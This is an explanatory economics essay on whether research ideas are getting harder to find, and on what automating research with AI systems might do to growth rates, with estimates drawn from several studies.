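*The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) uses data on 150,000 computer scientists and finds that many AI researchers moved to leading technology firms between 2005 and 2020. These researchers may publish less, but they may also have more computers and colleagues to work with. The move alone therefore does not show misallocation. To decide whether it slowed progress, we would need to know what they would have discovered in a university.

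### Have discoveries become less disruptive?

If researchers are working on narrower problems, their discoveries might change later work less. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023) reported such a decline in *Papers and Patents Are Becoming Less Disruptive over Time*, a study of 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. On their citation-based index, a paper scores close to 1 if later papers cite it without citing the work it built on, which suggests that it replaced that work. It scores close to −1 if they cite both. The average score fell by more than 90% for papers between 1945 and 2010, and by more than 78% for patents between 1980 and 2010.

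Holst and colleagues (2024) argued in *Dataset Artefacts Are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* that missing data caused most of the decline. If a database lists no references for a paper, it can't show that later papers cited both the paper and its references, so any citation gives the paper a perfect disruptiveness score. Such gaps are more common in older records. When Holst and colleagues removed the affected papers, the decline nearly disappeared. Other critics pointed out that reference lists have grown longer, which makes later authors more likely to cite both a paper and one of its references.

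Park and his co-authors replied that the decline remains when they allow for papers without references and changes in citation habits. But the critics have shown that the original estimate of its size is unreliable, and it is still uncertain how much of the decline is real.

Even a real decline in the average would be weak evidence about β, because the average falls whenever ordinary papers multiply faster than exceptional ones. Park and colleagues found that the number of highly disruptive works had stayed roughly constant. There are now many more researchers, so the number of such works per researcher has fallen, but we can't tell from this whether the cause is the supply of ideas, narrower training or pressure to publish.

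### What is left of the modern β?

The table applies the corrections to Bloom and colleagues' β of 3.1, with λ at 1. It assumes that each loss continued at the same rate from the 1930s to the early 2000s, although the evidence covers only part of that period. The last row is hypothetical, since nobody has a reliable figure for misallocation.

| Cause | Yearly loss per researcher | Reduction in β |
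|---|---|---|
| Falling average ability | 1.2% | 0.8 |
| Later start to research careers | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| Larger teams, if their inventions are no better | 1.4% | 0.9 |
| Misallocation, if it halved research output | 1.0% | 0.6 |

Correcting only for ability leaves a β of about 2.3. Making all four corrections lowers it to about 0.7, but together they almost certainly remove too much. Larger teams probably produce better inventions, and some teams may have grown because their members were less able, in which case the first and third rows partly count the same loss. A correction for equipment would probably raise β again. The evidence therefore supports a β for the ideas themselves that is well below 3 but not zero.

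Which figure to use depends on the purpose. A forecast of human research should correct for the fall in researchers' average ability, because that fall ends when researchers stop growing as a share of the workforce. The forecast should still include the burden of knowledge, since people will have to keep learning what earlier generations discovered.

Most of these mechanisms would have been weaker before formal research existed. Selection lowers the average ability of researchers only if they are a separate group that grows faster than the population. If any forager or farmer might improve a tool, there is no such group. This effect might have begun to matter in the industrial era, as more people took up inventing. Before formal research, equipment was also a smaller part of most inventive work, although an eighteenth-century engineer testing water wheels already needed models and instruments.

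The burden of knowledge is probably much older. Foragers had to learn how to find food and make tools, and without writing they had to remember all of it. Farming societies could divide knowledge between specialised crafts, but apprentices still spent years learning what their masters knew. Misallocation of talent is at least as old, since law and custom kept many capable people in work that gave them little chance to invent. But it would have raised the β of the farming era only if it worsened as technology improved, and we have no measure of whether it did.

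The comparison of eras that uses the whole population as research input needs no correction for selection, because moving people into research doesn't change the population's average ability. The modern β on that basis therefore stays at 1.4.

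## What would change if AI systems did the research?

Part of the modern β arises because people need longer training as knowledge grows and because the expansion of research has drawn in less able recruits. AI systems that could do a researcher's whole job would avoid some of this, because their owners could run as many copies as the available computers allow. Whether the historical β would still apply depends on how much of it comes from people rather than from the ideas themselves.

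### Which parts of β carry over?

In Kortum's search model with a fixed distribution of techniques, β depends only on how rare excellent techniques are, so switching from human researchers to AI systems would raise R or δ but would not change β.

AI could change how much researchers learn from earlier finds, though. With such learning, β is θ × (1 − m), where θ measures that rarity and m measures how much researchers learn from each find. A system that had read every relevant experiment might learn more than a person who had read a few hundred. If θ is 3, raising m from 0.3 to 0.6 lowers β from 2.1 to 1.2. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, add that ideas may get harder to find partly because a human brain can't consider large combinations of them at once. If so, β might be lower for larger AI models.

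The burden of knowledge would probably remain, but in a different form. Each human researcher has to learn a field separately, whereas a developer trains a model once and every copy starts with what the model learned. If the amount to learn doubles, training may cost twice as much, but a developer who also runs twice as many copies pays no more for training per copy. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that an AI system could spend the equivalent of a million years on a branch of mathematics that is only five years old. The burden could still matter if discoveries came so quickly that developers had to retrain their models constantly.

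Average researcher ability shouldn't fall as AI research expands, since a developer can copy the best model instead of hiring the next-best candidate. Removing this effect lowers β from 3.1 to about 2.3. Misallocation would probably persist, because firms would still use their AI systems for whatever is most profitable.

These corrections matter most if they move r across a threshold. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which AI systems do all the research but people are still needed to produce everything else. Better technology raises output, which pays for more computers and so for more research. Growth accelerates without limit only if r is above 1. If r is one third, automating research speeds up growth temporarily, but long-run growth rises only from a third of the population growth rate to half of it.

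With λ at 1, a β of 2.3 gives an r of 0.43, well below the threshold of 1. The lowest β from the human evidence, 0.7, gives an r of 1.4, which is above it. Ekerdt and Wu's figures are close to the threshold. Trammell and Korinek report Ekerdt and Wu's r, without the fall in ability, as about 0.6, but the values of β in Ekerdt and Wu's 2024 paper give 0.58 before the correction for ability and 1.08 after it. If 1.08 is right, the correction alone would turn a burst into an acceleration, but the estimate is much too uncertain to establish whether the true value is above or below 1.

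### Would AI researchers get in each other's way?

MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75 for human research, so a hundredfold increase in researchers speeds up progress only about thirtyfold. The 0.75 figure is an assumption they take from Bloom and colleagues, not an estimate.

They argue that λ would be closer to 1 for AI systems. They read Ekerdt and Wu as showing that about half of the apparent duplication among human researchers comes from a fall in average ability, which wouldn't occur with copies of a model. If that raised λ from 0.75 to 0.875, a hundredfold increase in research effort would speed up progress about 56-fold. But Ekerdt and Wu held λ at 1 and attributed the effect of ability to β. Ekerdt and Wu's result is a good reason to expect less drag on AI research overall, but it isn't evidence about how often AI systems would repeat each other's work.

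The value of λ also matters less than one might expect, provided it is the same for AI systems as for people. Historical growth mainly determines r, so a lower λ comes with a lower β. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, research effort grows fivefold every year for a decade after AI systems match the combined research effort of people. The table shows the progress that the idea production function implies for that decade, measured in the number of years the same progress would take if research effort grew at 4% a year.

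| λ for people | β | λ for AI systems | Years' worth of progress in the decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1 | 310 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 0.75 | 280 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 1 | 400 |

MacAskill and Moorhouse use the exponents in the second row and get slightly more than 300 years. The third row is higher because AI systems duplicate less work than the people whose record was used to estimate β.

The opposite is also possible, because copies of one model have the same training and may generate the same ideas first. Suppose a model is likely to generate 1,000 promising approaches to a problem, and each copy tries one at random. A hundred copies would try about 95 different approaches, and a thousand would try 632. Ten thousand would try all 1,000, but nine in ten copies would add nothing. λ would be close to 1 for the first hundred copies, about 0.6 at a thousand and almost zero at ten thousand.

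Copies of an AI model could avoid repeating each other's work by sharing a list of what they had tried, which rival human laboratories rarely do. But the list would stop helping once the copies had tried every approach the model can come up with. More progress would then require a differently trained model or new evidence from experiments.

The evidence is indirect because it comes from people who use AI tools. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) cites a study by Hao and colleagues of scientific papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who adopted AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, but the range of topics narrowed by 4.6%. The paper also cites Hill and Stein, who found that AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, led researchers to work more on proteins whose structure had been unknown. AI tools can therefore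 either concentrate research or spread it out, depending on what they make easier.

λ could even exceed 1. Trammell and Korinek point out that extra spending on human research buys more separate brains, which exchange information slowly. Extra spending on AI research could instead buy a larger system whose parts communicate quickly.

A more serious limit is that some research has to happen in sequence. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a version of their model in which AI systems first take on the tasks that can be done in parallel, leaving those that have to wait for earlier results, so λ falls as research effort grows. A ten-million-fold increase in research effort then raises annual growth from 1.5% to just under 20%, even with β at zero. With a constant λ of 0.75, the same increase would multiply growth about 180,000-fold before β slowed it down. They accept that in this version a century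 of progress in a decade is no longer clearly likely.

Historical data can't rule out an even stricter limit. Trammell and Korinek describe models in which growth approaches a ceiling no matter how many researchers there are. With λ and β both near zero, these models fit a century of steady growth. In these models, AI research would only bring growth up to the ceiling sooner. Better technology, such as faster instruments, might raise the ceiling, but nobody knows by how much.

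### When thinking is abundant and experiments are not

Research also needs laboratories, materials and time for experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat research input as a combination of thinking, weighted 0.7, and physical inputs, weighted 0.3, based on labour's share of American research spending. They assume an elasticity of substitution of 1, which means that enough extra thinking can always make up for a shortage of equipment.

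The table shows what happens if it can't, with physical inputs fixed and λ at 0.75. The last column shows how much thinking must increase to make growth ten times as fast immediately, before technology advances any further.

| Elasticity of substitution | Largest possible rise in research input | Rise in thinking needed for tenfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| No physical inputs needed | no limit | 22-fold |
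| 1 | no limit | 80-fold |
| 0.75 | 37-fold | 1,600-fold |
| 0.5 | 3.3-fold | impossible |

β is the same in every row, because a shortage of experiments limits how much research input the extra thinking creates, not how difficult the ideas are. But the shortage could easily look like a rise in β. Suppose the elasticity is 0.75, β is 2.4, and thinking becomes practically unlimited. Annual growth jumps from 1.25% to about 19%, but research input can't rise any further, so growth halves in about two years as technology advances. An economist who counted only AI systems as research input would see the input soaring while growth fell, and might conclude that ideas had suddenly become much harder to find.

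MacAskill and Moorhouse give several reasons to think that these limits would not prevent very rapid progress:

- Fields such as mathematics and computer science need few physical experiments, and overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest.
- AI systems could reuse old data, run simulations and plan each experiment with the equivalent of millions of years of thought.
- Firms would have strong incentives to build more laboratories, first with human workers and later with robots.

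The first reason is weaker than it looks, as they partly acknowledge. When a field improves quickly, its products become cheap, and it may shrink as a share of the economy. Agriculture, for example, now produces less than 1% of American output. Fields that improve slowly can therefore become a growing share of the economy.

MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical limits by assuming that a century of progress in a decade needs a 10,000-fold increase in thinking, instead of the 1,000-fold increase in their simple model. That is about right if the elasticity is 1. If it is 0.75, no amount of thinking would be enough unless physical inputs also grew. Their conclusion therefore depends heavily on the third reason, that firms would quickly expand the supply of experiments.

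Computing capacity can expand quickly. Trammell and Korinek estimate that if AI software were as capable and efficient as the brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. In AI research, however, experiments also run on computers, so running more virtual researchers leaves less capacity for their experiments.

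Some information may also come only from ordinary economic activity, such as making products and seeing how customers use them. Trammell and Korinek suggest that even a huge number of virtual Einsteins might eventually have to wait for the rest of the economy to produce this information. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect cognitive tasks that still need people to become bottlenecks too, although this would increase the pressure to automate them. They say it is unknown at what point such frictions would slow AI-driven AI research.

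### Help from other fields

So far, each estimate of β has described how progress in a field, or in a whole economy, affects its own later progress. Davidson and colleagues instead model research as a network in which advances and automation in one field make research in other fields more productive. For example, better chips help software researchers run more experiments, and better software helps engineers design chips.

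These spillovers mean that the β measured for one field may not be structural. An exponent is structural if it stays the same when circumstances change, such as when AI speeds up one field but not another. A simple two-field version shows the problem. Let A₁ be the technology of drug research and A₂ that of computing, with

growth rate of A₁ = constant × R × A₁^(−β₁) × A₂^σ

where β₁ is drug research's own exponent and σ (sigma) measures how much computing helps. If an economist ignores computing, the estimate will be

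measured β = β₁ − σ × (growth of A₂ / growth of A₁)

Suppose β₁ is 3, σ is 0.5 and computing advances four times as fast as drug research. The measured β is then 1. If AI systems speed up drug research until it advances as fast as computing, the measured β rises to 2.5, although neither β₁ nor σ has changed. A forecast based on the old value of 1 would be far too optimistic.

The low β for chips may have the same weakness. Trammell and Korinek calculate an r of about 5 for semiconductors but warn that this assumes the industry gained nothing from progress elsewhere. If it did benefit, and AI systems accelerated only chip research, that research would slow down more than its history suggests.

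Ignoring spillovers can also make a forecast too pessimistic. Suppose research input is constant, and progress in each of two fields slows that field's later growth with an exponent of 1. Each field would slow down in isolation. But if each also helps the other with a spillover (σ) of 1.2, growth in both accelerates, because the product of the two spillovers (1.44) is greater than the product of the two exponents (1).

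In Davidson and colleagues' model, growth accelerates when the feedback between fields and the feedback from higher output to research spending together outweigh diminishing returns. They calibrated a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% of research in other fields automated, growth in the simulation became infinite within six years.

No real economy can grow infinitely fast, so the useful result is that a little automation elsewhere can greatly strengthen the effect of automating software. The six-year figure is much less certain. The simulation is calibrated to trends from research done mostly by people, and it assumes the same relations will hold when AI systems take over.

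Davidson and colleagues also find that bottlenecks don't prevent the acceleration if automation spreads across tasks quickly enough. This fits the earlier example of experiments. At an elasticity of 0.75, unlimited thinking can raise research input at most 37-fold if scarce inputs have a weight of 0.3, but up to 1,000-fold if their weight falls to 0.1. Whether bottlenecks prevent the acceleration therefore depends on how quickly AI systems and robots learn to do the remaining tasks.

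### Faster innovation in smaller steps

AI might also change which ideas firms look for. In Bazzichi and colleagues' model, firms innovate by combining existing ideas and choose how different those ideas should be. Combinations of similar ideas succeed more often but add little to knowledge, while combinations of very different ideas usually fail but add much more when they work. AI does a given share of the research tasks and helps most with combinations of very different ideas, because these need knowledge from outside a firm's field. Automation therefore encourages firms, at first, to choose ideas that differ more.

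But a successful firm earns monopoly profits only until the next innovation replaces its product, and AI helps its rivals too. In the model, radical innovations shorten the monopoly further by opening up more opportunities for those rivals. Under some conditions, once automation passes a certain level, the threat of being replaced outweighs the help from AI, and firms choose less ambitious combinations.

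Bazzichi and colleagues find that knowledge growth could then either slow or speed up. Suppose one innovation a year raises knowledge by 10%. If firms switch to innovations that each raise it by 2%, growth falls to about 8% with four innovations a year but rises to about 12% with six. The researchers also show that if radical innovations opened no more opportunities for rivals than other innovations did, automation would always make firms more ambitious.

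In this model, the chance of success doesn't fall as knowledge accumulates, so β is zero at every level of automation. If growth slows, it is because competition has changed what firms try. The model applies to firms competing for temporary profits, and much less to a public laboratory that doesn't lose money when somebody improves on its work.

Theory doesn't give a clear prediction here. Bazzichi and colleagues describe work by Joshua Gans with almost the opposite pattern, in which moderately capable AI encourages incremental research and only very capable AI encourages novel research. That novel research can also slow growth, because it spreads knowledge more thinly. Trammell and Korinek mention another model in which AI speeds up only one of two stages of innovation. Firms that invest in the other stage then hold their monopolies for less time, and growth falls.

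### Would AI break the historical pattern?

The best argument for applying past estimates of β to AI research is that researchers have changed many times before. Brains grew during the foraging era, and people later adopted writing, printing and laboratories. Yet with the whole population as research input and a land share of one third, the estimates of β show no clear trend from foragers to the modern United States. These earlier changes may have raised δ or R without altering β, and AI may do the same.

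Even if β is constant, AI could cause extremely rapid growth. Full automation would restore the old feedback from output to research input, with machines in place of people. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources at less than 5% of output, so at least 95% would go to inputs that can grow with output. Adding an r of 0.32 to this 0.95 gives 1.27, above the threshold of 1 for acceleration.

The best argument against applying the historical estimate of β to AI is that all the researchers behind it were human. Foragers and modern scientists have very different tools and institutions, but all of them had to learn from the beginning, and none could be copied. The historical record therefore has no variation in these two features, which AI would change. Even for humans, the evidence for a constant β is weak, because it depends on the assumed land share.

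This argument is most persuasive for λ and for the parts of β that come from training and ability. It is much weaker for the rarity of good techniques, because a researcher that can be copied still has to find them. Even if AI systems thought exactly like people, a λ that fits past growth in research effort may be badly wrong for a much larger increase. American research effort rose 23-fold over about 70 years, while MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario has it rising about ten-million-fold in ten years.

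## What have measurements of AI research shown so far?

The short record of AI research is the closest evidence we have on how quickly improvements to AI become harder to find. The technology level in this field is usually algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability. Halving the computation needed to train an equally capable model doubles efficiency. Estimates of r for AI and other software range from about 0.8 to 4. Humans did almost all of the research that these estimates cover, and the estimates that analysts use in forecasts depend heavily on the analysts' own adjustments.

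### Estimates from software that people wrote

Most later work starts from the 2024 survey by Erdil and colleagues. They used records of software efficiency in several fields to fit versions of the idea production function that allow for random shocks. They measured research input by the number of researchers in each field. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) lists the central estimates below. The last column is 1/r, which equals β if λ is 1.

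| Field | r | β |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan within fixed limits) | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Image recognition, training efficiency | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, data needed for training | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Boolean satisfiability (testing whether a logical formula can be true) | 3.5 | 0.3 |

All five values of r lie between those for the American economy (about a third) and semiconductors (about 5). The estimate for image recognition has the most influence on forecasts because it is the closest to modern AI. Its 5th and 95th percentiles are 0.8 and 2.4. Eth and Davidson note that the true range is wider because the number of researchers may be the wrong measure of input.

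These estimates have a more basic problem. Erdil and colleagues say that any serious measure of research input should at least fit the data better than a model in which research has no effect (λ = 0), but they often found that no measure did. This could happen even if research does drive progress, because efficiency and the number of researchers both tend to rise over time, so a model with a steady trend may fit almost as well. Estimates of r therefore often rest on the assumption that the extra research caused the progress.

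Chess also shows how hard it is to match researchers to results. Stockfish, a leading chess program, became much more efficient in 2020 when its developers added neural networks, but a count of chess programmers leaves out most of the people who made neural networks work.

Progress also varies widely between kinds of software. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a test in which satisfiability programs from 2019, running on hardware from around 1999, solved about as many problems as programs from the early 2000s running on 2019 hardware. Two decades of better software therefore helped about as much as two decades of better hardware. But Eth and Davidson cite a broad survey of algorithms in which nearly half of the classes had hardly improved in several decades.

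Eth and Davidson use the same survey to calculate an r of about 4 for algorithms in general. The median class of algorithms became 28% more efficient each year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. They advise particular caution with this result, which is warranted because most programmers don't do research on algorithms.

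### How an estimate of 1.4 became 1.2

Eth and Davidson ask whether progress would speed up or slow down if AI systems did all AI research on a fixed stock of hardware. Suppose one AI system writes one research paper a month and two papers double efficiency. The first doubling then takes two months, after which the same hardware can run two systems. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two systems need three months, so progress is slowing. If it takes three papers, they need a month and a half, so progress is speeding up. If it takes four, they need two months again and the pace is constant, which corresponds to an r of 1.

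Eth and Davidson think the measured r of 1.4 is too low for this purpose. It leaves out improvements that developers make after the main training run, such as better prompting, and it doesn't fully count new capabilities. They suggest that correcting each of these could raise r by up to a factor of two, which leads them to a best guess of 1 to 4. They then reduce this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had more and more hardware for experiments.

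Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make similar adjustments one at a time:

| Step | r after the step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | 1.4 | Estimated from data |
| Count the value of better capabilities | 2.8 | Small experiments and studies of human productivity |
| Add improvements made after training | 4 | Judgement |
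| Stop the growth of computation for experiments | 3 | Judgement |
| Fix the scale of the hardware | 1.7 | Ratio of two measured rates of progress |
| Let returns worsen by 2030 | 1.2 | Assumption |

Only the first figure is a measurement of r, though the fifth step uses data indirectly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that training efficiency in image recognition doubled every nine months, while OpenAI found a doubling time of 16 months when it held performance fixed. Davidson and Houlden attribute the whole difference to growing hardware scale, although the two studies also covered different years.

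The second step doubles r by changing the unit of technology, so that one doubling of training efficiency counts as two doublings of software. Davidson and Houlden have a good reason for the conversion, because progress speeds up only if better software supplies enough extra research labour, and a more capable model supplies more than one that is merely cheaper to run. The size of the conversion is much less certain. Small experiments suggest a factor of 1.7 and studies of human productivity suggest 2.5. When Davidson and Houlden count only savings in running costs, not gains in capability, they get an r between 1 and 2.

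The fourth step is hard to reconcile with the rest of Davidson and Houlden's model. Their r is αλ/β, where α is the share of research that depends on thinking rather than experiments. Their median values are 0.5 for α, 0.6 for λ and 0.25 for β, so λ/β is 2.4, twice their r. If the supply of useful experiments had been growing as fast as the number of researchers, stopping its growth would halve r, from 4 to 2. They reduce it only to 3. With an α of 0.5, that implies useful experiments had been growing a third as fast as researchers.

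That may be right. They argue that the most informative experiments are about as large as the training runs of leading models, and that the number of experiments of this size has not grown. But if we reduce r to 2 instead and apply the remaining steps in proportion, the final estimate is about 0.8, so whether the median is above or below 1 depends on this judgement alone.

The final step matters most for whether returns are constant. With α and λ fixed, a falling r means a rising β. Davidson and Houlden assume that r declines steadily as software improves and reaches zero at a physical limit about ten orders of magnitude away. Some decline is inevitable if such a limit exists, but it could come much later or much sooner. They point out that returns diminish faster in most other fields, which makes the assumption reasonable but is not a measurement of the decline in software.

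Their range of 0.4 to 3.6 comes from dividing and multiplying the median of 1.2 by three, so it isn't a statistical confidence interval. In their simulation, the second doubling of software takes about 3% less time than the first if r starts at 1.2, 14% less if it starts at 3.6, and 37% more if it starts at 0.4. Even when r starts at the median, acceleration ends about a sixth of the way to the limit, measured in doublings, because r has fallen to 1 by then.

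### Dividing growth in efficiency by growth in research

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues took a more direct approach to language models, using the formula for steady growth, in which r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Their research input combines human researchers, computation for experiments, and computation for running the AI systems that help with research. They weight the growth of each component by its share of research spending. If a company spends efficiently, that share, written as a fraction, equals the percentage by which total research input rises when the company has 1% more of that component.

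AI companies don't publish these shares, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that research input tripled each year. They also assume that efficiency tripled each year, a figure they take from *Algorithmic progress in language models*. These growth rates give an r of 1, but that value is rough because both rates are rough.

Other estimates of efficiency growth vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, both of which include improvements after the main training run. They also report that the computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

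The next table shows how r depends on these choices. Its values are calculated from growth rates that Cunningham and colleagues collected and are not published estimates. The first row uses staff growth of 2.5-fold a year, because total staff at leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year. The second row adds experimental computation, on the assumption that it grew as fast as the total supply of AI chips, 3.3-fold a year. Salaries get a third of the weight in this row because one study found that they made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models.

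| Research input | Growth per year | r if efficiency grows 3-fold | r if efficiency grows 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | 2.5-fold | 1.2 | 2.5 |
| Staff and experimental computation | 3.0-fold | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| The same, plus AI systems that write code | 4.8-fold | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| All researchers in the field, if they grow 30% a year | 1.3-fold | 4.2 | 8.8 |

(The 1.2 in the first row matches Davidson and Houlden's median only by coincidence.)

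Adding experimental computation lowers r by only about a sixth, because computation grew only a little faster than staff. The third row is hypothetical but shows how quickly the estimate may be changing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run AI systems for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If such systems averaged 5% of research spending and their use kept growing at that pace for a year, r would be about 30% lower than in the second row.

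The last row is also hypothetical, but it illustrates the most important choice, which is whom to count as researchers. Leading companies use ideas from universities and from each other. If we count everybody in the field, the number of researchers has probably grown much more slowly than the staff of a few young companies, and r is several times as high. Total staff is also an imperfect count of researchers, because a company that starts selling products hires many people who do no research.

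The method's need for steady growth is less of a problem for AI research than for the whole economy, because the inputs to AI research grow so quickly that growth should settle down much faster after a disturbance. For example, if λ is 1, research input triples each year, and efficiency starts out growing at twice its steady rate, then its growth rate falls halfway to the steady rate in about four months. The same adjustment can take decades for the whole economy. The method still fails if growth in research input suddenly speeds up, as the figures from OpenAI suggest it might have.

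### Did the hardware do some of the work?

A more serious problem is that algorithms may have improved partly because developers trained larger models. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and others, who argue that efficiency in the main stage of training grew 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the leading models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. With staff growing 2.5-fold a year, r is 1.0 at the scale of the leading models and about 0.4 at small scale.

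Some algorithms save little computation in small models but a great deal in large ones. Each time developers built a bigger model, these algorithms saved more computation without any new research, and the usual method counts that gain as progress in ideas. These gains would stop on fixed hardware, so the lower value may better indicate what AI researchers could achieve without more chips.

But researchers may have concentrated on algorithms for large models because they expected to have more computation every year. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if computation stopped growing, people or AI systems would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs. In that case, an r of 0.4 is too pessimistic, but we can't tell by how much from a period in which hardware always grew.

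### A return of 15% and a return of 9%

Cunningham and colleagues also ask whether AI systems already improve AI research enough to sustain an acceleration. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. The researchers calculate that progress would accelerate without any growth in staff or hardware if each extra point raised research productivity by at least 15%, but they roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%.

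This return is not r. It measures how much research effort a more capable model adds, while r measures how much technology a given amount of research effort produces. The feedback from AI to AI research depends on both:

strength of the feedback = r × (extra research effort per point) × 6.5

A model gains an estimated 6.5 points when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7, based on how scores rise with training computation. Acceleration requires a strength above 1, so with r at 1, each point must add more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

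The 9% comes from a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said its Claude models made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues assume there was no gain in February 2025, when the best Claude model scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8. Productivity that grows by about 9% with each point quadruples over 16 points. They think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate. Engineers' work is also only part of research. If that work has a weight of one third, research effort grows by only about 3% per point.

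However, an average over 16 points may hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four. The average would still be 9%, but each of the last four points would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say there is ample evidence that this return has been increasing, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

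The conclusion also depends on the assumption that r is 1. With a gain of 9% per point, the feedback strength is then 0.56, and an r of 1.8 would raise it to 1. Several values in the table above are higher than 1.8, including the 2.5 for staff alone with tenfold growth in efficiency. If r is 0.4, each point would have to add well over 30% for the feedback strength to reach 1.

### More research effort or easier ideas?

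Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI systems are contributing more to research. In a survey by METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared research decisions, its Mythos Preview model did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

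Self-reports and lines of code are weak measures of research. Even if they were accurate, they would mainly show that research input had grown. An AI system that lets a researcher run four experiments in the time one used to take raises research input (R) but does not in itself change β.

Leaving out AI's contribution to research makes ideas look easier to find than they are. Suppose a company's staff grows 2.5-fold in a year and AI doubles what each person can do, so research input grows fivefold. If efficiency triples, r is about 0.7, but counting only staff gives 1.2. As AI does more of the work, an estimate based on staff could keep rising while the true r stays constant.

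Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study that provides some early evidence on the returns to extra spending on AI researchers. In the study, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress almost stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending in a run. Human contributors cost roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, and their returns fell much more slowly.

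The agents may have run out of improvements they could think of, like the copies of one model that all try the same thousand approaches. This would give AI systems a low λ at high spending, without ideas becoming any harder for people to find. But the METR curve comes from a single run on one well-studied problem, and a more capable model might keep finding improvements for much longer.

### Can a few years of AI research reveal a change in β?

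In one respect, AI is an unusually good place to look for a change in returns. American TFP roughly tripled in 70 years, or about one and a half doublings. The computation needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years, which is more than nine doublings of efficiency. If β had changed over that period, the effect on research productivity should have been much larger than in the economic record.

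The measurements are too imprecise to show whether r has changed. We would need an early and a late estimate of r that define efficiency and research input the same way, but the published figures cover different things. The estimate of threefold annual efficiency growth covers the main stage of training, while the tenfold estimate also includes everything developers do afterwards. Switching from the first to the second roughly doubles r even if nothing has changed.

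Efficiency is growing three- to tenfold a year and staff two- to threefold, so r could be anywhere from 1.0 to 3.3. β could therefore have tripled, or fallen by two thirds, with r still in that range.

Comparing AI with earlier eras is even less informative. An r of 1 to 3 is several times that of the modern American economy, but r is even higher for semiconductors, which belong to the same era. AI's r could be high just because ideas in software stay easy to find for longer. One such field is not enough to show that the returns to research in general have shifted.

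These records also cannot show whether β is different for AI researchers, because people made most of the discoveries. If λ is 1, an r between 1.0 and 3.3 implies a β between 0.3 and 1.0 for human research on AI. That is well below the 3.1 for the American economy and close to the values for chips and other software. The small-scale figures, which may better describe research on fixed hardware, give a β of about 2.3.
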